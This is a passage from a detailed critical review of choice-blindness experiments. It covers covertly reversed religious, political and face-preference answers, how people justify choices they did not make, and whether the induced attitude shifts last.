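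The Lund group had planned to study religion for some time. *How To Change the Opinion On Opinion Change?*, Hall's report on a research grant awarded in 2013, describes the aim of building a computational model relating choice blindness to people's moral, religious and political opinions. One of the project's main collaborators was Ryan McKay of Royal Holloway in the UK, who studies religious belief.

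McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, report three studies in which they reversed people's answers to questions about religion, including whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good in the world. A substantial portion of participants endorsed the reversed answers and gave reasons for them. Belief in an afterlife is a particularly good test because it can be reversed exactly, since either there is life after death or there is not. By contrast, someone might think that religion does about as much good as harm.

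People will therefore sometimes defend the opposite of their religious beliefs, just as participants in the park defended the opposite of their moral opinions. It is less clear whether they hold religious or moral beliefs more firmly. In the moral survey, detection depended on how extreme the original rating was, and may also have depended on the size of the reversal. A fair comparison would have to match religious and moral answers on both factors, and give people equally clear chances to object.

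McKay and colleagues also found that religious participants were no less likely than atheists to detect a reversal, so the results do not suggest that religious people are especially easy to mislead about their own views. They are weaker evidence on whether commitment helps people detect reversals, because a convinced atheist may be just as committed as a convinced believer. To test this, researchers would need to compare people who are sure of their position, on either side, with people who are not.

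The reversals caused a large shift towards the false answers in the religious attitudes that participants later expressed. The effect size was greater than 1 as measured by Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1 means the average person in one group scores higher than about 84% of people in the other.

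McKay and colleagues wanted a reliable way to change religious beliefs in an experiment, so that researchers could study the effects of those beliefs. Participants in such experiments may pick up on cues about what the researcher hopes to find, which psychologists call demand characteristics, and answer accordingly. A hidden reversal largely avoids this problem, because people who think an answer is their own have no reason to suspect that the researcher supplied it. They may still want to appear consistent, though. Someone who has just defended the existence of an afterlife could find it awkward to deny it a few questions later, even if their belief has not changed.

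## Reversed answers on political issues

Elections let researchers test whether a false answer has wider effects, because they can ask people how they intend to vote before and after the trick. Researchers have altered people's political answers shortly before elections in Sweden, Argentina and the United States. Many of the Swedes then changed how they said they would vote. Hardly any of the Argentines did, and the Americans' overall view of the candidates did not change.

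### Sweden, 2010

Late in the 2010 Swedish general election campaign, a left-wing coalition of Social Democrats and Greens was in a close race with a conservative coalition. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 160 people in Malmö and Lund who intended to vote but had not yet done so.

Participants first marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line that ran from extremely certain to vote for the left to extremely certain to vote for the right, with undecided at the midpoint. They then rated their agreement with 12 statements on which the coalitions disagreed, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased".

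This time the experimenters changed the participants' ratings, instead of the statements as in the moral survey. The experimenter watched the participant fill in the form and secretly filled in a copy of the answer section, with marks that favoured the other coalition. The copy had adhesive on its back and was hidden under the experimenter's notebook. When the participant handed the form back, the experimenter put the notebook down on it, and the copy stuck over the original answers. The experimenters did this to 113 people. The other 47, the control group, discussed their real answers.

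On average, the experimenter altered 6.8 of the 12 answers and moved each by 36 mm. Participants explained about four of the altered answers and corrected about one, a correction rate of 22%. Of the participants, 47% corrected nothing. People who called themselves politically engaged, or certain of their views, corrected no more answers than anyone else. Only one person suspected that the experimenter had tampered with the form.

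The experimenter then covered the form with a transparent sheet, coloured red and blue to show which coalition each answer favoured, and counted up the answers with the participant. For 92% of participants the total favoured the wrong coalition, and all of them accepted it as their own. This result adds less than it seems to because, as Hall and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who accepts the answers has little choice but to accept the sum. Participants had discussed only about four of their roughly seven altered answers, so most of the alterations were still on the form even if they had corrected one.

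Finally, participants marked their voting intention again. Those with altered answers moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the coalition their score favoured, compared with 1.7 mm in the control group. The control group's real scores would usually have favoured the coalition they already supported, so moving towards that coalition generally meant becoming more certain. If people drifted towards the middle when asked a second time, the control average should have been negative. The shift among those with altered answers therefore seems to be an effect of the procedure.

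### What the 48% contains

Hall and colleagues concluded that 48% of participants were willing to consider changing coalition, while polls put the share of voters open to a swing at 10% at most. Their figure combines four groups. Some 10% of participants switched from one coalition to the other, 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, 6% went from undecided to supporting a coalition, and 12% were undecided both times. (Rounding accounts for the missing percentage point.)

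The trick had no visible effect on the last group. The last two groups together made up the 18% of participants who were undecided before anyone altered their answers, nearly twice the figure from the polls. Either the sample was less settled than the electorate, or a line with a midpoint makes it easier for people to say they are undecided.

The change attributable to the experiment is the 29% of participants who gave up a side they had declared minutes earlier, a little over a third of those who had a side to begin with. This is still a large share so close to an election.

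Strandberg's doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes* (2020), gives a different total for the same experiment, with 45% shifting toward the false score. This total seems to leave out the 12% who stayed undecided and to add another 10% who moved at least 20 mm without changing category. It is probably slightly too high, because the 6% who went from undecided to a side moved 12 mm on average with a standard deviation of 27 mm, a spread wide enough that some of them must have moved away from the false score.

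The contrast with the polls is also less direct than the paper's title suggests. A poll records how many people are undecided. It isn't meant to predict how the others would react if they were misled into thinking that most of their own opinions favoured the other side. When the study came out, the political scientist John Sides (2013) made a related point in *How Persuadable Are Voters*, calling the result striking but wondering whether the trick had any real-world analogue.

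Ordinary campaigning does move some voters. In 2010, 17% of Swedish voters chose a different party from the one they had intended to vote for, according to *Swedish Voting Behavior 1956-2022* (Oscarsson, Holmberg and Karlsson, 2026). That figure includes people who moved between parties in the same coalition, so fewer than 17% switched sides.

Hall and colleagues think that 48% is more likely to be too low than too high, because people who have already stated a voting intention will want to give the same one again. But these participants had also just argued for several of the other side's policies and helped to count the score, so a wish to seem consistent could have led them either to keep their intention or to change it. Nobody knows how long the new intentions would have lasted, since the experimenters revealed the trick straight afterwards. Some participants who had not changed their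 voting intention were relieved to hear about the trick, including one who said, "I'm not a social democrat after all!"

### Argentina, 2015

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) adapted the Swedish study for the run-off in Argentina's presidential election between Daniel Scioli, the governing Peronist party's candidate, and Mauricio Macri, who led the opposition. Argentine parties do not fit neatly on a left-right scale, so the 12 statements covered issues that divided supporters of the president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, from her critics.

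Three trained magicians ran a live version with 56 participants in Buenos Aires during the week before the vote. They used a switched answer sheet and a transparent scoring sheet, as in Sweden. Participants detected 53 of the 131 altered answers they discussed (40%), and 48 of the 56 missed at least one. Yet nobody who initially intended to vote for one of the candidates changed their mind. When the researchers asked why, people mostly mentioned strong feelings against the other party or gave roundabout reasons why the questions had not touched on their beliefs.

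A web version reached far more people through Twitter and Facebook, and 3,106 finished it. After they had rated all 12 statements, the site showed them four of their answers again, one at a time. For the 2,472 people in the treatment group, the site had moved the second and fourth of these answers to the opposite side of the midpoint, at 40 or 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. It then asked participants how confident they were in each answer and whether they wanted to change it.

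Participants asked to change 45% of the false answers and about 7% of the real ones, so some of the apparent detections must have been ordinary changes of mind. About 33% of the treatment group dropped out, compared with 27% of the control group. Some of those extra dropouts may have left because an answer looked wrong.

The web version did not actually score participants' answers. Whatever they had answered, the site told them that a complex algorithm had found their opinions closer to those of the candidate they did not intend to vote for. Afterwards, only 5% of the treatment group and 3.9% of the control group changed their voting intention, a difference that could easily be chance. It is unclear from the paper whether the control group also saw this announcement. If both groups saw it, the comparison shows only that two false answers did not make the announcement more persuasive.

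The large sample also shows which false answers people caught. Each side's voters were best at catching them on the issues central to its case, which were social programmes and the distribution of wealth for Scioli's voters, and accusations of corruption against the government for Macri's. This fits the suggestion that participants in the Swedish moral survey noticed reversals on questions they had already thought about.

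People also caught more of the false answers when their original answer had been strong. Because every false answer landed at 40 or 60, strong answers had also moved further, so the effect of strength is hard to separate from that of distance, as in the moral survey. Distance may not fully explain the corrections, since the corrected answers in the Swedish election study had not moved any further than the others. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Strandberg, Hall and colleagues, 2019), 118 people discussed political answers that a computer had moved to the opposite side, and they corrected 58.4% of the altered answers. They corrected more of their extreme answers, but how important they said the issue was and how certain they said they felt about it did not help to predict corrections.

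### Less confidence in answers that people let stand

In the Argentine study, 816 people, about a third of the treatment group, did not ask to change either false answer. Most of them (60%) gave both false answers lower confidence ratings than both real ones. If the ratings were unrelated to which answers were false, about one in six people would be expected to do this.

The false answers were all close to the midpoint, and people tend to be less confident about mild answers, which could explain the lower confidence in the false ones. Rieznik and colleagues therefore compared undetected false answers with real answers from the same part of the scale. Average confidence was 74.2 out of 100 for the false answers and 80.4 for the real ones, and the gap appeared for each of the 12 statements.

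Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection of self-deception" and propose that a separate mechanism in the brain monitors people's explanations of their own choices. The data can be explained without such a mechanism if people keep some of their original attitude. Suppose a woman strongly favours a policy, and the site tells her that she is mildly against it. She may not remember her original answer, or object strongly enough to change this one, but what remains of her original attitude could make her hesitate when asked how confident she is in it.

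The detection may also have been conscious. The only test of awareness was whether people wanted to change the answer, so anyone who thought it looked a bit off but clicked on, or who spotted the change but couldn't be bothered to fix it, would count as having noticed nothing. Still, the result is evidence that people can let a false answer stand without adopting it.

### The United States, 2016

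Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, moved participants' answers towards the middle instead of to the opposite side. They approached people near the venue of the first 2016 presidential debate and in New York parks in the week of the debate, and included 122 of them in the analysis. Participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as "trustworthy" and "experienced", by marking a line with one candidate's picture at each end.

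For 69 of the participants, the experimenter used a copied answer sheet to make most of their ratings more moderate. Participants corrected only 12% of the altered ratings they discussed. One man had placed "experienced" at 94% on Clinton's side but was shown a rating of 59%. He explained that both candidates were experienced, because Trump was a successful businessman and Clinton had spent years in office.

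The transparent sheet now had a zone for each candidate and a zone labelled "open-minded" that covered the middle 30% of the line. The alterations raised the average number of open-minded answers from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 12. When the experimenter asked participants why most of their answers fell in this zone, 94% justified it.

That percentage is hard to compare with the Swedish 92%. A quarter of these participants had given mostly open-minded answers, so the score was roughly true for them. Most people also like to think of themselves as open-minded. Strandberg and colleagues concede that the result might have been different if they had called participants "wishy-washy" instead.

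Almost everyone in New York supported Clinton, so a few days before the election Strandberg and colleagues ran an online version with 498 Americans. In the experimental group of 405, the program moved five of each person's ratings towards the middle. It then asked participants to look over their answers, supposedly because the order of the questions might have influenced how they responded. They corrected 41% of the altered ratings. About 38% corrected none, and 18% corrected all five.

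Clinton's supporters corrected an average of 2.32 ratings out of five and Trump's supporters 2.36, and 71% and 73% respectively went on to justify their open-mindedness. The paper's subtitle describes Democrats and Republicans as "equally susceptible", which is a little strong. Strandberg and colleagues classified people by their trait ratings, not by party, and only 75 of the 498 counted as Trump supporters. The results rule out a large difference, but one side could still correct about half a rating more than the other on average.

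People online corrected far more ratings than people in New York, and several differences could explain this. The website told them to check their answers, and most people have seen a website malfunction but don't expect the answers on a paper form to change. People online also had no experimenter in front of them and did not have to explain each rating aloud. Strandberg and colleagues list most of these differences but cannot separate their effects.

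Neither experiment changed people's overall judgement of the candidates. In New York, the average gap between the competence ratings of Clinton and Trump was 53 points on a 100-point scale after the trick and 48 in the control group. Online, each candidate's supporters still favoured that candidate. This is not very surprising, because a rating of 59% still leans towards Clinton, so her supporters could accept it without contradicting their preference. The study can't show whether the trick affected voting intentions, since the New York experimenters asked about them only after revealing it.

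### Why votes moved in Sweden but not in Argentina

| Experiment | Altered answers corrected | What the score favoured | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, on paper | 22% | The other coalition | 10% switched sides, 19% became undecided |
| Argentina, live | 40% | The other candidate | Nobody changed their vote |
| Argentina, online | 45% | The other candidate | 5% changed, against 3.9% of controls |
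| United States, on paper | 12% | "Open-minded" | No change in competence ratings |
| United States, online | 41% | Various degrees of "open-minded" | No change in preference |

Part of the gap between the Swedish and Argentine results comes from a difference in measurement. The Swedish average of 15.9 mm includes many small movements along a line, while Rieznik and colleagues report only whether people changed their stated vote. The closest Swedish equivalent is the 10% who switched sides. At that rate, five or six of the 56 people in Buenos Aires would have switched, but none did, and that difference is probably too big to be chance.

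Age does not explain the gap between the Swedish and Argentine results. The Swedes were younger than the people in Buenos Aires, averaging 30 against 42, but the Argentines online also averaged about 30 and hardly moved. Age also made no difference within the Swedish sample. The presence of an experimenter and a score that people could see being added up cannot explain the gap either, because the live Argentine version had both.

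Participants themselves gave party loyalty as the explanation. Around half of the Swedes who were not influenced by the false score mentioned their ideological identity or how they had voted before, and the Argentines spoke of their feelings about the other party. Swedish voters may also have had weaker loyalties. Oscarsson and colleagues report that about a quarter of Swedes considered themselves adherents of a party in 2010, down from 65% in 1968. In 2010, 58% of voters said that a party's policy on issues they cared about was one of their most important reasons for choosing it, and 11% said the same of feeling like a supporter. If policy matters this much to them, a score based on issues ought to influence them.

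But these are people's own accounts of why they did something, and Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers gives reason not to rely on such accounts. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that participants who dismissed the score as missing their real concerns may have been rationalising. The two studies also did not measure party loyalty in the same way, so they cannot show that it was stronger in Argentina. The Swedish data give the idea some support, since people who kept their voting intention had been more certain of it at the start, but self-rated political engagement did not predict who changed their intention.

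The summed score could have an effect of its own. In Sweden, people with more lopsided scores shifted further, although the correlation was modest (0.28). But the researchers didn't assign the scores at random. How lopsided a score was depended on the person's original answers, how many of them the experimenter altered and how many the person corrected, and any of these could be related to how firmly the person held their views. None of these studies isolated the effect of the score, which would require altering everyone's answers and showing the total to only half the participants.

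Many Europeans get genuine scores of this kind before elections from voting advice applications, which ask about policies and rank the parties by how well they match. Frese, Hix and Lachat, in *Quality Not Quantity*, encouraged a random half of about 6,500 people in Germany, Italy and France to use one before the 2024 European Parliament election. Those encouraged were no more likely than the rest to abandon the party they had first preferred. However, users were 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for a party that came top of their ranking than for one that narrowly missed the top place. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz pooled 22 studies of these tools and found weaker effects in experiments than in other kinds of research.

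So few voters seem to change their minds because of a score alone. The comparison is rough, because these researchers asked people about their votes after the election, while the Swedish participants marked their line moments after seeing the total. A genuine score also usually matches what the voter already thinks. But unlike the Swedish participants, users of these tools do not have to defend their answers to anyone.

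Before seeing the score, the Swedes also argued for roughly twice as many positions that were not their own as the participants in Buenos Aires did. The average Swede discussed 4.0 altered answers and let 3.1 stand, compared with about 2.3 and 1.4 in Buenos Aires. People in the Argentine web version did not have to give any reasons. This could explain the difference in results without reference to national politics. Later work by the Lund group, which followed political attitudes for a week, also found larger shifts among people who had explained the false answers than among those who had only confirmed them. Researchers could test the idea within a single country by randomly varying how many altered answers each person has to explain.

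## What people say when they explain a choice they did not make

If arguing for a false answer can change people's minds, it matters where the arguments come from. The Lund group recorded participants' explanations from the start, and compared their explanations after a swap with those for choices they had really made. The researchers expected huge differences before the first experiment but found hardly any, and began to wonder whether people also make up their reasons for genuine choices.

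### Reasons that fit only one of the faces

Some explanations cannot describe the original choice. Johansson and colleagues quote a participant who had picked a dark-haired woman, received a photograph of a blonde woman instead and said, "I chose her because I love blondes". In his thesis, Johansson mentions explanations that cited earrings only the rejected woman wore. Other explanations fit only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph was not smiling.

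In the 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues put an explanation in either of these groups only if all three raters agreed. They arranged the rest on a rough scale from invented to truthful, with very enthusiastic or detailed explanations towards the invented end and "I don't know" towards the truthful end. Only the two ends are certain. A participant who says "I simply love this girl" about the wrong photograph could still be thinking of the right one.

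Researchers cannot sort explanations of genuine choices by which face the reasons fit, because the photograph shows the woman the participant chose. To compare these explanations with those given for swapped photographs, the Lund group had to study how people talked rather than whether their reasons matched the face.

### How similar the explanations are

In a 2005 study, raters scored participants' explanations from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty, without knowing which ones followed a swap. The scores did not differ between swapped and genuine choices. They averaged between 3.1 and 3.5, which suggests that participants were not too bored to show emotion or certainty. Participants did question their own motives more often after a swap, though in only 5% of those explanations.

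These explanations were very short, averaging 33 characters after a genuine choice and 38 after a swap, about the length of "she has nice eyes and a warm smile". An explanation that short has little room for signs of whether the person actually made the choice.

In the 2006 study, Johansson and colleagues therefore tried to get people to say more. Eighty people followed the same procedure as in 2005, with four seconds for each pair of faces. In one condition, the experimenter asked for reasons and then kept quiet, and the explanations averaged 20 words. In the other, the experimenter nodded, smiled and asked "what more?" for up to a minute, which raised the average to 97 words. Johansson and colleagues excluded 23 unusable recordings and 66 swaps that participants had detected, leaving 228 explanations of genuine choices and 163 of swapped ones.

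One person explained a genuine choice by saying that the woman seemed to need a holiday at the beach, and another admired a "generous nose" after a swap. Nothing in the wording shows which remark followed the swap.

Johansson and colleagues counted words and pauses that might reveal hesitation, emotion, mental effort or deceit. Their measures included hedges such as "perhaps" and "I suppose", silences of more than half a second, laughter, verb tenses, and first-person pronouns, which liars tend to use less. Only two differences between genuine and swapped choices were statistically significant by the usual standard, both in the longer explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words after genuine choices and 7.8% after swaps, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%.

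Neither difference appeared in the short explanations or in the ones from 2005. Johansson and colleagues used more than thirty measures, so we would expect one or two such results by chance alone. However, both differences were in the direction they had predicted. People should have fewer details to give about a face they had rejected, and less praise for it.

The researchers also used latent semantic analysis, which places words in a 150-dimensional space so that words used in similar contexts across a large body of text, such as "love" and "like", lie close together. They gave each explanation the average position of its words, then checked whether the swapped and genuine explanations lay further apart than groups formed at random. They again found little difference. But the analysis did not include the photographs, so it could not detect that someone had praised blonde hair after choosing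 a dark-haired woman.

### From similar wording to invented reasons

The Lund group's inference can be set out in three steps:

1. People's explanations of swapped choices closely resemble their explanations of genuine choices.
2. People construct their explanations of swapped choices when asked, since they never made those choices.
3. So people may also construct their explanations of genuine choices when asked.

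The group has been fairly careful about the conclusion. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues called it a "radical reading", on which confabulation would be the norm and truthful reporting would have to be argued for. In their reply to Moore and Haggard's commentary a year later, they described it as a difficult hypothesis that still had to be tested, and said they would have preferred to find clear differences.

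The similarity between explanations of real and swapped choices is only weak evidence that people did not remember their reasons for the real ones. It would be strong evidence if remembered reasons sounded different from invented ones, but there is little reason to expect them to. For instance, someone who remembers that a shop closes at six and someone who guesses it from the hours of other shops will both say "six".

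Johansson and colleagues point out that untrained people distinguish lies from truths at about chance level, and that word-counting software gets only 60–65% right. They use this to show how subtle differences in wording can be. However, it also weakens the inference from similar wording to similar origins, because lies and honest reports have different origins but nearly the same wording.

The measures may also have missed real differences. In the short explanations, people paused silently 3.6 times per hundred words after a swap and 1.8 times after a genuine choice, but the number of pauses varied so much that the difference was not significant. Hedges made up 6.5% of the words after a swap and 6.0% after a genuine choice. By a rough calculation from the paper's standard errors, the true rate could be almost 50% higher after a swap.

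Johansson and colleagues reply that the same measures revealed more than twenty differences between men and women, so they cannot be very insensitive. This is a reasonable check, but it makes the measures look more sensitive than they are, because the statistical tests treated every explanation as if it came from a different person. A woman who uses many pronouns probably does so in all of her explanations, so counting each one separately makes a difference between the sexes look more certain than it is. It makes a difference between swapped and genuine choices look less certain, because the same people explained both kinds. Comparing each person's explanations of swapped choices with their explanations of genuine ones would have removed much of the variation in how people talk and made a real difference easier to find.

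The researchers also had to leave out the swaps that people noticed, which removed many of the explanations most likely to sound doubtful. This selection accounts for some of the similarity in certainty.

The second step also has a problem, because people don't always construct a new explanation after a swap. In the pension experiment, McLaughlin and Somerville found that most explanations of undetected replacements described the fund the person had originally picked. Johansson and colleagues consider whether their participants were also giving their original reasons, and reject the idea because the explanations often matched the new face so well. That is convincing for the man who loved blondes, but it can't settle whether somebody who liked the woman's eyes was describing the new face or the original one.

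People may explain their genuine choices correctly even if they construct the explanations afterwards. Suppose a woman picks a face because of its smile. When the experimenter asks why, she looks at the photograph, sees the smile and mentions it. She has inferred her reason from the photograph, and she is right. The same method fails if the experimenter has swapped the photograph, but the evidence hardly ever changes like this outside a laboratory.

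### A long interview about one choice

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, French researchers who specialise in interviewing people about their experiences, suspected that participants who look at a photograph and are asked "why?" simply comment on what they see, without going back to the moment when they chose. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), they repeated the experiment with 30 students, using the photographs from the 2006 study, to find out whether people could do better.

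Each student was due to see three swaps. After two of the swaps, the student looked at the photograph and explained the choice as usual. After the other, the photograph stayed face down while the experimenter interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes.

The interviewer asked the student to return to the moment of choosing, hear the question again and picture both faces. The interviewer then went through the choice step by step, asking what the student had looked at first, what happened next and how the student knew that they had decided. The interviewer never asked why, and brought students back to the moment whenever they began to generalise or justify themselves. From time to time, the interviewer had them picture the faces again, for example by asking how large they appeared. The student turned over the card only after these questions.

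| | After the interview | After an ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Detected on seeing the photograph | 8 of 25 (32%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Detected only in later questioning | 12 of 25 (48%) | 11 of 48 (23%) |
| Total | 20 of 25 (80%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The immediate detections are better evidence than the later ones. When the experimenter later asked which photographs had been swapped, a student who was guessing might well pick the one choice that had led to a half-hour interview. Petitmengin and colleagues quote one answer, "This was when you asked me a lot of questions". The immediate detections do not have this problem, and they were still about three times as common after the interview, although there were only thirteen in all.

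The experimenter who swapped the cards also conducted the interviews, and so knew the photograph on the table was the wrong one. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the recordings to make sure the interviewer had not suggested anything about the faces. This makes obvious hints unlikely, but an interviewer who hopes for a detection may persist longer. Every interview followed a swap, so we cannot tell how often someone who has spent half an hour picturing a face would wrongly reject the right photograph.

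Students had looked at the pair for about three seconds, and after the interview many of them could recognise that the face was wrong. They had taken no longer over these choices than over the others, so they probably had not studied the faces more carefully. So people who miss a swap in the ordinary version have often stored the face they chose and could remember it with help, but nothing leads them to try.

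Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain reliable access to how they made a choice. The interviews did produce much richer accounts, averaging 2,900 words compared with 208. Some students described laying one face over the other in their minds, like tracing paper. Others imagined saying hello to each woman and judged how she would react.

But a student who remembered the face well enough to detect the swap could still be wrong about why they had preferred it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, for example, knew which stockings they had picked. Petitmengin and colleagues themselves attribute the higher detection rate to the repeated requests to picture the faces, and the richer accounts to the number of questions. They argue that the accounts must also be reliable because they rest on the same successful act of remembering, but this doesn't follow.

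One of the published interviews shows how hard it can be to interpret a changed explanation. A student called Rodolphe first said that when he saw the woman he preferred, he told himself the other one would need something special to compete with her. The interviewer asked how this had happened and whether he had said it in his head. After long silences, Rodolphe said that he had not put anything into words and that it had been pure emotion. He may have been correcting a loose description, or he may have been looking for a better answer because the interviewer kept asking, and we cannot determine which from the detection rate.

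Petitmengin and colleagues suggest checking parts of these accounts against recordings of eye movements, which would show whether a student who claimed to have looked at the left-hand face first had done so. This would test whether people remember the steps of a choice, but not whether they know its cause.

The interview may have strengthened the students' memory as well as revealing it, since recalling something repeatedly makes it easier to recall later. It also kept the wrong face out of sight while they talked. In the ordinary trials, students saw the wrong face before they had said anything, so it could shape their whole explanation. Two more groups could test these possibilities separately. One would explain a choice briefly with the photograph face down, and the other would spend half an hour picturing the faces without discussing how they chose. If either group detected as many swaps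 as the interviewed students, the interview's questions about how they chose would not explain the improved detection.

The interview could also have changed what students were willing to report. Petitmengin and colleagues think that people in the ordinary version trust the experimenter too much to suspect a trick, and that the interview made students more confident in their own memory. Trust does seem to matter, since people in the three experiments of *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* reported more mismatches when the experimenters seemed less reliable.

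### People who reject their own arguments

Researchers can also study people's reasons by showing them their own and saying they came from someone else. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, did this with logic problems, where answers can be right or wrong. They asked 237 Americans online to solve five problems and write an argument for each answer. The participants then saw each problem again with their earlier answer, alongside a different answer and argument from "another participant", and could change their minds.

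On the fourth problem, the program showed participants an answer they had not given as if it were theirs, and presented their real answer and argument as another person's. It attributed the correct answer to those who had been wrong, and a common wrong answer to those who had been right.

When the researchers described the trick afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it, though only about a third of these could identify the problem. Of the 108 people in the analysis who had not noticed, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier and kept the answer the program had given them. The 108 rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones.

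In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument and could revise the answer. Writing the argument corrected few mistakes. Of the 86 people who later missed the switch, only 19 changed their answer at this stage, and the group was no more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. When the same arguments were presented as someone else's, these people rejected 69% of the ones for wrong answers and 43% of the ones for right answers.

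Trouche and colleagues conclude that people are lazy when they produce arguments but careful when they judge other people's. The 56% is weak evidence for this, because someone who ignored the argument and kept the answer on the screen would also count as rejecting it. They also report that correct answers rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment, but the program had just given the correct answer to everyone who had been wrong. If all 108 people had kept the answers the program gave them, without reading any argument, 59% would have been right.

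The gap between right and wrong answers is more informative. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the possibility that the people who missed the switch were not paying much attention, since those who noticed it had tended to do better on the problems. But a complete lack of attention would not explain the gap, because people would then have rejected good and bad arguments equally often. It seems harder to rule out that those who had been wrong, and now had the correct answer in front of them, kept it because they could see that it was correct. They could have done so without finding any fault in their old argument. Showing people their own argument under another name without changing the answer attributed to them would help separate these explanations.

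People in the moral survey defended an opinion they did not hold because it seemed to be theirs, while many people here were not persuaded by their own reasoning when it seemed to be someone else's. Together with the second experiment, in which most people kept their intuitive answer while writing an argument for it, this result suggests that the written reasons often did little to produce the answer. But Trouche and colleagues asked people to argue for their answer, not to explain how they arrived at it, so a person could know that they had followed a hunch and still write down the best argument they could find.

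## Whether the swapped answer lasts

The reasons people give for an answer could affect what they think afterwards, even if those reasons did little to produce it. Someone who accepts the wrong photograph and praises the woman in it might keep preferring her, or might return to their first choice as soon as the experimenter asks again. Most experiments so far cannot show which happens, because the experimenters revealed the trick within minutes, even to the Swedish voters who had just changed how they intended to vote.

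### Choosing between the same faces again

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people, using the same numbers of pairs, explanations and swaps as in 2005. After each explanation, participants rated the face in their hand out of ten and then rated the other face. They later chose from each pair again, with no swaps, and finished by rating every face on its own.

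When participants had received the face they chose, they picked it again 93% of the time. After a swap, they repeated their original choice only 57% of the time. This fell to 44% for swaps they never reported, so they now preferred the face they had turned down more often than not.

Weak preferences can explain only a little of the drop. People may be more likely to miss a swap when they hardly prefer either face, and they would then also be more likely to change their choice without any trick. But participants changed 7% of the choices that involved no swap. Even if all such changes had been among the choices with unreported swaps, participants would still have repeated about 90% of those choices.

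Most of the change came from participants liking the swapped-in face more. In the final ratings, a rejected face averaged 5.2 if the experimenter had passed it off as the participant's choice and 4.6 otherwise. The faces participants had chosen averaged 5.5 after a swap and 5.7 otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment also helped with an older problem in research reporting that people like an option more after choosing it. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Chen and Risen pointed out that the chosen object's rating would tend to rise relative to the other's even if choosing had no effect on preferences. Suppose a woman gives two paintings the same rating but actually likes the first slightly more. She will probably choose the first and then rate it higher, because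 her choice and her second rating both reflect a preference that her first rating missed. Chen and Risen found the same pattern when people chose only after both sets of ratings, too late for the choice to influence either.

A swap avoids this problem because the experimenter decides at random which face a person seems to have chosen. Johansson and colleagues compared trials in which participants received the left-hand face with trials in which they received the right-hand one, regardless of which they had picked. Their real preferences should have been the same on average in both groups. By the end, participants rated the left-hand face 0.9 points above the other if they had received it, and 0.1 points below if they had not.

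Participants had also looked longer at the face they received, and people tend to like things more as they become familiar. In a second experiment, 20 people did the card trick without any ratings. Another 20 openly received either the face they had chosen or the one they had rejected, and looked at it for ten seconds. Openly receiving the rejected face lowered the share of repeated choices from 88% to 78%, which could be chance, while a swap lowered it from 83% to 62%. Johansson and colleagues conclude that exposure cannot be the mechanism. It is probably not the whole explanation, but the drop without a swap was nearly half as large as the drop with one, and the experiment was too small to show that exposure contributes nothing.

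Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) raised a different objection in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*: participants at Lund always rated the supposedly chosen face before the other one. If they lazily gave the first face the higher rating, that rating could look like a change of preference and carry over into their later answers. The objection does not apply to the second experiment, which had no ratings.

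Taya and colleagues had 32 people in Singapore choose between twenty pairs of faces on a computer and type explanations for ten of the choices, five of them after a swap. About six minutes after choosing, the participants rated each face separately. Twenty-five of them rated the faces again online an average of 16 days later.

The researchers calculated how far each person's rating of the chosen face exceeded their rating of the rejected one, in standard deviations of that person's ratings. After six minutes, the gap was 0.68 for choices that participants had not explained, 0.91 for genuine choices they had explained, and 0.38 for swapped ones. At the second rating, the gaps were 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55, respectively. The effects of the swap and of explaining a genuine choice had both disappeared, although a sample of 25 could have missed small remaining effects.

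### Following political attitudes for a week

Participants had no reason to think about these strangers' faces again, so the fading of the effect is not very surprising. Political attitudes could be different. For *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues altered people's answers to a political survey and kept the trick secret for a week.

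In the first experiment, 140 people at Lund University rated twelve policy proposals on a tablet by marking a line from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). One proposal was to give all elementary school pupils free help with homework. The experimenter then went through four of the ratings with each participant. The tablet had moved two of the four to random points on the opposite half of the line, between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85.

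Participants read each statement aloud and said whether they agreed with it and how strongly. A random half also explained why. Everyone could press a button to change a rating. A few minutes later, they filled in a paper questionnaire that mixed these statements with new ones, and about six days later they filled in another.

Strandberg and colleagues measured how far people's ratings moved on a 100 mm line, flipping the scale where necessary so that every original rating counted as agreement. A change from 25 to 60, for example, became a change from 75 to 40, which is 35 mm towards the false answer. Unmanipulated ratings moved by only 1 or 2 mm. Manipulated ratings moved 12.8 mm further than that within minutes, and the difference was still 4.6 mm after a week. In a second experiment with 232 people, the corresponding differences were 12.1 and 7.3 mm.

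Strandberg and colleagues also counted how many ratings crossed the midline, turning agreement into disagreement or the reverse. The last row of this table combines their figures for corrected and accepted ratings, weighted by the number of each.

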